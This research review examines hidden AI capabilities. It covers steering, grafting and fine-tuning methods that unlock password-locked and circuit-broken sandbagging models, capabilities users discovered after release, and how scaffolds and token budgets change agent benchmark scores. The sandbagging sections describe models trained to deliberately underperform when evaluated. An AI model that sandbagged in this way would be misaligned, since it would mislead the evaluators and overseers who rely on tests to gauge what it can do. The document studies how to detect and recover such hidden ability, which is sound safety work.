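The evidence on coding is weaker. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models that specialise in code. On a general model, Qwen3-4B, it recovered 39%, and it lowered the model's score by 22 percentage points when the password was present. Le and colleagues built these coding models themselves and say their locks may have been easier to undo than the 2025 locks. Steering can therefore restore some hidden coding ability, but these findings don't overturn the earlier result.

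Grafting also needs recordings of the model performing well. Two to five pairs of recordings, made with and without the password, were enough, but a tester who could already get the model to perform well would have little need for grafting. When Le and colleagues tried to recover hazardous knowledge without using the password at all, they closed only about 28% of the gap. Using recordings from harmless science questions, they closed about 90%, but those recordings still required the password.

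### Where to intervene, and how to do without the password

The same three researchers took up these problems in two more papers. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) ask why an edit works at some layers but not others. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) They propose that early layers write a signal to answer badly and a later layer reads it and determines the answer, so an edit made too early gets overwritten and one made too late comes after the answer is determined.

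The grafting experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and several kinds of lock. Some models had a password, some had learned through reinforcement learning to do badly on anything that looked like an evaluation, and some had a prompt telling them to answer badly. An edit at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. This makes it less likely that grafting works only because of some peculiarity of passwords.

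Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, then used 40 questions with known answers instead of recordings of good performance. For each question, they worked out how the model's scores for the four options would have to change for the correct option to come first. They then looked for a single list of numbers that, when added to the activations at one layer, would move the scores in the right direction on all 40 questions.

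On new questions, average accuracy across six locked models rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same number of answers reached 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. Forty answers to four-option questions carry at most 80 bits, far too little to teach a model science. In one of the models, the list had 3,584 numbers, about one for every 3,000 that fine-tuning adjusted.

Added numbers that roughly fit the 40 answers usually worked better on new questions than numbers that fit them exactly, probably because the exact fit depended on features of those particular questions. The change that unlocked the models was also almost unrelated to the recorded difference between locked and unlocked activations. There seem to be several ways to release the same ability, so a tester doesn't have to find the exact mechanism that holds it back.

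### Circuit-broken models

*The Elicitation Game* also included circuit-broken models, which were meant to be harder to unlock. To make one, researchers train a password-locked model further, so that without the password its activations end up far from their original values. The ability survives this training, and in a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of the original level.

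Grafting failed on this model, which did slightly worse afterwards (a recovery of −11%). Fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. Le and colleagues also tried the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and the results show that multiple-choice tests can make a method look much better than it is. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But much of the text was incoherent when the model wrote freely, and recovery was only 35% on a score that required coherent answers.

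Tan and colleagues restored the full ability in circuit-broken versions of their three models. They saved what the attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, computed from the password. They then inserted the result while the model answered questions without the password. The exact password mattered surprisingly little, but the method still needs a passage that unlocks the model. It confirms that the ability is present, but it is less useful for finding an ability when no such passage is known.

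### Comparing the methods on the same models

One group of researchers wrote all three of these steering papers, and most of their tests used the same set of science questions. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from larger models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They told four models with 20 to 70 billion weights to answer badly, and studied their attention heads, the small units that make up the attention mechanism. They found heads that normally worked closely with a group of others but did so less when the model underperformed.

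Switching these heads off raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22%. Across the four models, the change lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models weren't underperforming, so it mainly affected the underperformance. Training a small number of parameters in the chosen heads on four correct examples raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 68% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples. This method combines steering with training, so the result doesn't show that steering alone is enough.

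Niyigaba and colleagues also tested several methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. To find the right heads without the password, they compared the model's normal activity with its activity after they had begun its answer with a few words that committed it to answering correctly. The table gives each method's accuracy.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
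|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training the chosen attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the password-locked models, the two prompting methods did about as well as any other, and ordinary fine-tuning did badly. Fine-tuning may have had too few examples here, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred multiple-choice examples. On the circuit-broken base model, writing the start of the answer worked very well, but solved examples did not. No method did best on all four models, so a tester who tried only one method could have missed much of the hidden performance.

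The 2026 work overturns the claim that steering fails on password-locked multiple-choice tasks, but its results are less conclusive for coding and for circuit-broken models. It also weakens the case for relying on fine-tuning alone, especially when testers have few examples.

### How a lock differs from natural dormancy

Deliberately locking an ability may make it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained their models to do the task well, so good performance may have been easier to elicit than in a model that had picked up the same skill incidentally. The locked models had also learned to attempt the task, though badly, so reinforcement learning had something to reward. A model with a naturally dormant ability might never make a useful attempt.

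Fine-tuning might also create only a shallow lock. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch to apply chains of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some had the lock from the start of training, and others got it afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. This is reassuring, but these models, with 18 million weights and 32 functions to learn, are far simpler than a language model with billions of weights.

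A password lock is also simple, because one switch controls everything. Le and colleagues found that the direction they learned from school science questions also unlocked questions about hazardous biology, so it seemed to represent holding back in general. But a direction learned from models told to answer badly recovered about 0% in models with a trained password lock. Someone investigating a naturally dormant ability doesn't know what is holding it back, and can't assume that one direction controls it.

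In one of their experiments, they used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform when writing free text, which spread the underperformance over the whole answer instead of concentrating it where the model chose a letter. In three of four usable runs, no edit recovered the ability without damaging the writing. If natural dormancy is similarly spread out, recovery rates near 100% on locked models probably overstate what steering would achieve.

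### Abilities that nobody hid

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that models can have an ability without showing it, even when they have no lock. The researchers trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. During training, they repeatedly asked the models for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to treat colour and size as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

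When given ordinary requests for small blue circles, some of the five models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. But all five could draw them after about 6,000 steps if the researchers added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request. Asking for a more intense blue than usual also worked from about the same point.

Neither trick worked much earlier than that. If the interventions were strong enough to produce the right picture by themselves, without the model having learned anything, they should have worked on earlier copies too. Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained model that reads the request and put it into earlier copies of the same model. With this change, copies from about the stage at which the two tricks began to work could draw small blue circles. So the models had first learned to draw the new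 combination, and only later to connect the ordinary request with it.

The researchers found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, a model still didn't reliably produce women wearing hats when asked, but it could when they changed its internal representation. More training doesn't always close the gap.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an ability that ordinary prompts don't elicit, but not how common this is. The images in the main experiment were tiny and had only a few properties, and the researchers knew exactly which combination to look for. A large language model has far more possible combinations of skills.

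Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether models recognise three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read these three things from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, before the models wrote anything. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the researchers asked the models the same questions in words, the models got all three right for only 54% to 69% of requests.

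This might mean that the models contain information that they can't reliably output. But the probes learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models had only written definitions and four examples. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests, not the models' activations, scored 83% to 86%, also well above the models' own scores. Much of the gap may therefore come from the extra training examples.

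A second test was more favourable to the idea. It used requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number of items. The probes got all three answers right for 58% to 62% of these requests, against 36% to 39% for the classifiers that saw only the text. The activations seem to contain information beyond the surface wording. But Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool, so it may not amount to an ability that better elicitation could bring out.

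Researchers can use limited fine-tuning to look for natural cases without a password or a recording of the behaviour. Besides the false claims about running code, Kane and colleagues studied a habit that nobody had planted in Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to write as if distressed after several rounds of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of an adapter's parameters on examples of distressed replies brought out the habit in Gemma about as strongly as training the whole adapter did, but not in two models that didn't have it.

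That experiment was about a habit rather than a skill, but a search for dormant skills could use the same comparison. The hard part would be deciding what to search for. Kane and colleagues could write examples of distressed replies because another team had already noticed Gemma's habit, but someone testing for an unnoticed ability would first have to guess what it might be.

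## Abilities found in language models after release

Once a company releases a model, thousands of users guess at what it can do, and some of them find abilities that few people expected. Like a case report in medicine, each discovery shows that something can happen, but even many of them don't show how often it does.

| Ability | Model and first outside access | First public reports | What was missing | Delay |
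|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in written steps | GPT-3, June 2020 | July 2020 | A prompt that led the model to write out its working | About 1 month |
| Chess at the level of a good club player | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | September 2023 | A prompt laid out like the record of a game | Days |
| Better chess from a chat model | GPT-4o, May 2024 | November 2024 | An instruction to repeat the game so far before each move | About 6 months |
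| Working out where a photograph was taken | o3, April 2025 | April 2025 | Little except somebody trying it | Days |

The delays run to the first public reports, so people at OpenAI, which made all four models, may have known earlier.

### What users found in 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and a limited number of outsiders were using it by June. OpenAI's own tests had shown that it failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was among the early testers, dates the discovery of a workaround to July. Some of the discoverers played AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. When they wrote a fictional conversation in which a character solved a problem one step at a time, the model could solve arithmetic problems that it got wrong when asked directly.

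It isn't always clear how much of the work the model did in these early demonstrations. The forum post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. GPT-3 helped suggest the method, but the poster then ran two conversations, one to pick out the next number and the other to keep a running total. The model still struggled with large additions. Another user pasted in the same opening question and got a useless reply, and the poster admitted almost giving up several times. If a prompt has to supply the whole method, a success shows only that the model can carry out the individual steps.

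OpenAI's tests had underestimated GPT-3's grasp of word meanings as well as its arithmetic. GPT-3 had scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. Putting commas in long numbers greatly improved its arithmetic, because of how the software splits text into tokens. By 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020) was reminding other users that sampling from a model can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

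### The papers of 2022

Academic researchers measured the effect much later. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems before each new question. The ordinary version gave only the final answer to each solved problem, while the other also included a few sentences of working, which they called a chain of thought.

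One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

Worked examples raised the score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 18% to 57% on GSM8K, the school maths problems described earlier. Other researchers had reached 55% by fine-tuning GPT-3 for the task and using a second model to check its answers. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent working that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly.

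Written steps probably help because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, every stage of the sum must fit into that calculation. Once it has written that 3 apples are left, it can use the 3 from the text in the next step. Gwern suggests that models don't write out steps unprompted because people rarely show their working in ordinary writing, so a model trained to continue such text goes straight to an answer.

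Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations. When they had the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it more tokens but no intermediate results, it did about as well as with ordinary prompting. Having it write the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the examples did more than activate relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K.

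"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a check of 50 correct answers from Google's LaMDA model, in which the working was sound in 48. The paper concludes that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

In May 2022 a second group showed that the examples weren't necessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." After the model had written out its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and ran the model again to get a final answer. They tested this on twelve sets of questions, mostly with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

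The wording mattered, as these MultiArith scores show:

| Phrase at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |

The single word "First" worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", so the prompt only had to be an opening that people usually follow with a series of steps, not an explanation of how to reason. The full sentence helped little on arithmetic problems with only one step, and it slightly lowered the score on a set of commonsense questions.

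Some of the other gains came from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% score suggests that many replies were in the wrong form. When Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with "The answer is" instead of "The answer (Yes or No) is", the improvement disappeared, with the model scoring 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The same change made little difference on MultiArith, where the model scored 22.7% without the phrase and 79.3% with it, so the arithmetic result is much more secure.

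### Whether the 2020 model had the ability

The 2022 scores came from different models than the one OpenAI released in 2020, though people often attribute them to it. The best-known result of Wei and colleagues came from PaLM, which the public could not use, and the largest model they list under the name GPT-3 is text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues note that the data behind text-davinci-002 ran up to June 2021, a year after outsiders began using GPT-3, so its weights must have differed from those of the 2020 model.

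Fortunately, an appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* also gives MultiArith scores for the original GPT-3, which OpenAI still offered under the name davinci:

| Prompt | davinci (original GPT-3) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 8.1% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% |
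| Eight examples with working | 44.3% | 36.8% | 93.0% |

Unless OpenAI had changed the model but kept its name, the 2020 weights could solve at least 44% of these problems, although the model solved only 3% when asked directly. Eight examples can't teach a model to add and multiply, and eight examples that gave just the answers raised its score to only 8%. So most of the gain must have come from getting the model to write out steps it could already perform. Clark's remark about GPT-3's overhang, quoted in Willison (2023), was right for arithmetic.

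But the famous sentence alone got the original model to only 19%. These scores don't show how much of the rise from 19% to 78.7% came from new skill and how much from a greater tendency to respond to the sentence. Kojima and colleagues argue that OpenAI had not designed the later models specifically for multi-step reasoning, but they list the lack of public information about the training data as a limitation. Gwern cites the same family of models as an example of fine-tuning that encourages step-by-step answers.

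Smaller models lacked the ability, and the phrase couldn't create it. A version of the original GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights scored 1.5% without the phrase and 2.3% with it. GPT-2, from 2019, fell from 3.2% to 2.2%.

How long the ability went unused depends on which discovery counts. Users found it within about two months of OpenAI's announcement. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published a similar prompt, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure its effect across many tasks. Wei and colleagues' paper first appeared in January 2022, 20 months after the announcement. Kojima and colleagues' paper appeared 24 months after the announcement and tested Reynolds and McDonell's prompt, with which the model solved 72.2% of the problems in MultiArith.

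Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, puts the gap before the paper by Wei and colleagues at 19 months. He describes people discovering a year and a half late that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. That was true of most researchers, but not of the hobbyists. Most of the delay came after game players had found the ability and discussed it on forums, but before researchers adopted it and measured it under controlled conditions.

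A developer that tested GPT-3's arithmetic in June 2020 with the prompts then in use would have recorded a score far below what the model could achieve.

### Chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation. Almost immediately, the programmer Grant Slatton reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. He had earlier concluded from testing chat models that GPT models couldn't play chess. His new prompt looked like the written record of a game, and the model supplied the next move.

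Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, then played the model against chess programs. He estimated its rating at about 1750 and found that it tried an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat version of GPT-3.5 and even GPT-4 were much less reliable.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight played a range of language models against the chess program Stockfish on its easiest setting. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct won every game, while the other models, including newer and larger ones, played terribly. About a week later, Dynomight found that GPT-4o played much better if it had to repeat all the moves of the game before choosing its next one. This probably helped because it made the model's answer look like a game record, the form most chess takes in training data. GPT-4o had been public for six months, and the improvement required no change to its weights.

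The conversational format therefore hid some of GPT-4o's chess skill. The format can't explain all the poor play, because base models from other companies, which had no chat training, also played badly. Their training data may have contained less good chess. OpenAI researchers mentioned in a 2023 paper that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had similar data, it had an ability that most competing models never acquired.

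### Places in photographs

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that can crop and enlarge a picture while working on it. Within days, users were sharing examples of o3 using plants, road markings or the style of a building to work out where a photograph had been taken. In the game GeoGuessr, people guess locations from street-level pictures. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, lost to o3 over five rounds. The writer Scott Alexander gave o3 harder pictures with few obvious clues. It correctly placed a rocky slope in the Nepalese Himalayas but got some of the others wrong.

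The ability of o3 to find locations from pictures surprised the public more than it can have surprised OpenAI. The safety documentation for GPT-4's image features, released in September 2023, already discussed tests of this ability. OpenAI therefore knew 19 months before o3 that its models had some skill of this kind, though o3 may have been much better at it. This makes it a weak example of an undiscovered ability, like Mollick's Blender film.

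The reports about o3 also don't separate what was new in its weights from what users would have found in older models if they had looked. Telling the two apart would require testing the earlier models on the same pictures, with equally good prompts and the same tools for enlarging details.

### Rerunning older models on problems solved in 2026

A more direct test would be to give a math problem that AI first solved in 2026 to a model released a year or two earlier, with better prompts or much more computing time. If the older model solved it, the ability was already in its weights but unused. Kojima and colleagues ran a small version of this test for arithmetic when they added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for the original GPT-3.

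It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for the problems solved in 2026. Without one, the new solutions don't show how much unused mathematical ability the older models had, because the newer models may simply be better at mathematics.

A convincing rerun would have to keep the older model off the internet, where it might find the published proof. The model's weights would also have to predate the solution, which is easiest to guarantee for a model that people can download. The prompt would have to leave out anything learned from the solution, because a hint to look for a counterexample or to borrow a technique from another field might give away the hardest part of the problem.

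Researchers would also need to report how many attempts the model made and who picked the correct one. A proof-checking program might find one good proof among a million bad ones, but a model that needed that many attempts would have had the ability in a much weaker sense than one that succeeded on its third.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can include only the abilities that somebody eventually found. If people study each new model closely for a year and then move on to its successor, almost every recorded delay between release and discovery will be under 12 months, even if a typical latent ability would take five years to find. The short delays in the cases above are therefore weak evidence that users find most abilities quickly.

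Researchers have less reason to search an old model once a better one is available. If they find an ability in the new model, they may never check whether the old one had it too, and they can't check if the developer has withdrawn the old model. The abilities on record also tend to be easy to recognise. Anyone can check a sum or whether a chess move is legal, but few people could recognise an unusually good plan for a chemical process.

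Other biases make latent abilities look more common than they are. People share surprising successes and rarely report the prompts that didn't work. Some reported successes will turn out to be luck, memorised answers or, as with StrategyQA, a change in how the tester asked for the answer. To estimate how common latent abilities are, researchers would need to choose a list of skills in advance, search equally thoroughly for each one, and record failures as well as successes.

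## What prompts, tools and scaffolds add to a fixed model

Researchers can measure how much of a model's ability ordinary use leaves untouched by keeping the model fixed, changing its prompt, tools, scaffold or computing budget, and running the same tasks again. Unlike a collection of case reports, these experiments also include the changes that don't help. Results so far range from no measurable gain to a tripled score.

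### Putting different gains on one scale

If a tool adds 7 points to one test and a prompt adds 10 points to another, it isn't obvious which improvement is bigger. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted them into compute-equivalent gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used published results for five types of technique, some of which include a little fine-tuning. The table gives an example of each type.

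| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for written steps | Over 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries out programs, tests them and searches for better ones | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
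| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 200 times higher |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure the same model's score with the new technique.
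3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step usually needs an assumption about how scores rise with training computation. Suppose that ten times the computation adds 10 points to a test, and that a web browser adds 7. If each further tenfold increase would also add 10 points, matching the browser's gain would take 10^(7/10), or about five, times the computation. Davidson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an improved method for training a model to check maths solutions. The method added 8 points, and 200 times the computation had added 20, so the method was equivalent to increasing computation by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

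Many of the estimates are only minimums. The tool-using model in the table had 6.7 billion weights and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training computation.

Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This mattered in 2023 because most forecasts of AI progress focused on the size of training runs.

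The measure can mislead, though, when extra training barely raises a test score. If ten times the computation added only 2 points, the same browser would have a gain of 10^(7/2), or more than 3,000, without being any more useful. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million from one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths test, and they considered some of their estimates of this kind implausible. They also had to rely on results from researchers who may have chosen tests that suited their own techniques. The gains are often narrow, too. For example, the tool-using model was not significantly better at translation, even though it had access to a translation system.

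Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong, because two techniques that mostly fix the same mistakes may help little more than one. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, concluded that there wasn't enough data to forecast how such gains would grow over time, and that experiments on how techniques combine should be a priority.

### METR's 2024 experiment

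In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measured the gains itself on 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering hard science questions with the help of the web. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on each task.

METR started with the base version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. It then kept the scaffold and swapped in the post-trained versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. Finally, it kept the June version and improved the scaffold by adopting OpenAI's format for calling tools and adding tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organising the model's reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, fine-tuned on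 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's prompts, tools and extra computation added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so it is easy to make an agent worse by accident.

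Some of the 26 points probably reflect ability that the base model already had, but the experiment doesn't show how much. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work might have raised its 5% score. Outsiders may also be able to add more than 8 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR expected that considerable improvement was still possible. Still, the result suggests that modest work on a scaffold adds much less once a developer has trained the model to follow instructions and use tools.

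### Small and large differences in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and some people doubted METR's results because METR used simpler scaffolds. In METR's ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. In February 2026 METR tested whether the choice of scaffold mattered by comparing the agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

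Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than METR's agents, ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how stable the ranking was, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. People mostly use these products interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user.

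Pass rates also differed little in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), which tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 programming tasks in three open-source scaffolds. For each model, the best and worst scaffolds were at most 8 percentage points apart. Token use varied much more. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but it used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns per task, so most of the difference came from the number of tokens in each turn. Vats and Golev suggest that the growing history in each request, the tool descriptions and differences in how the scaffolds counted tokens all contributed.

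Larger differences appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The team that runs the test had given every model the same scaffold, CORE-Agent. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini tried Claude Code, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) reports these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
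|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 got its higher score with the cheaper setup. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a total cost of $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reported a controlled comparison of five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model was tested in a ReAct scaffold and in two scaffolds that planned in advance. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the worst scaffold and 84% in the best, a difference of 28 points. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

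The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The two planning scaffolds shared a set of tools, while ReAct had a different set. The planning scaffolds helped Opus by similar amounts, so some of their advantage over ReAct may have come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which could make a written plan more helpful than it would be in normal use.

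### Why the results disagree

How much a new scaffold adds depends heavily on how good the original one was. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench but nothing measurable in METR's experiment. The model and the product were nominally the same in both, so the model's fit with Claude Code can't be the whole explanation. CORE-Agent, the original scaffold on CORE-Bench, seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly, since the model scored lower in it than the older Opus 4.1 did. The CORE-Bench team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones, but isn't sure. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already worked well, so there was less to gain.

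Adding features doesn't reliably improve a scaffold. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o's published scores on the same software problems ranged from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another, but a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools could do nearly as well as a full framework. Finding the right design automatically is also hard. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 the full records of failed research runs and asking it to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems.

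How much a scaffold helps also depends on the type of task, because a scaffold can help only with things the task requires. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, differences between scaffolds for 12%, and some scaffolds suiting some models better than others for another 12%. The rest was variation between repeated runs. On questions about patient histories too long for the model to read at once, the two scaffold shares together rose from 24% to 40%.

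Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. One part summarised the history when it grew too long, and for this experiment they deliberately made the space available small. Without summarising, a Qwen model's success rate on long web browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history overflowed the space in 67 of 72 runs. Removing it made almost no difference on medical calculations, which are much shorter. In the ordinary scaffolds, which had more space, summarising happened in only 2% to 5% of runs.

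Small samples also hide real differences. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the 8-point gap Vats and Golev found has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. Their experiment is good evidence that the scaffolds differ greatly in cost, but it can't rule out a fairly large difference in pass rate. CORE-Bench is also small, and its leaderboard lists only one run for each agent in the table above, so the smaller differences there may be partly due to luck.

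Grading errors can make a scaffold look better or worse than it is. After the switch to Claude Code, the CORE-Bench team checked Opus 4.5's failures by hand and found that the grading program had rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences or because the agent had used another valid method. The team regraded eight tasks and removed one that nobody could reproduce any more, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Only the 42% and 78% scores came from the same grading, so the rise from 42% to 95%, which people sometimes quote as the effect of the scaffold, also includes the effect of these corrections. METR also found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs before comparing the agents.

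Since the effect varies so much, two models' scores are hard to compare if their developers used different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance in models.

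### More computing time per task

A longer attempt gives an agent time to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. In METR's 2024 experiment, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. By 2026, a limit that low would have cut off many attempts that went on to succeed. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved recent models' performance on software tasks by about 25%. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. On a longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million.

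The token budget also changes estimates of the time horizon. AISI defined the horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Someone who tested each new model with the same small budget would underestimate both its ability and the speed of progress.

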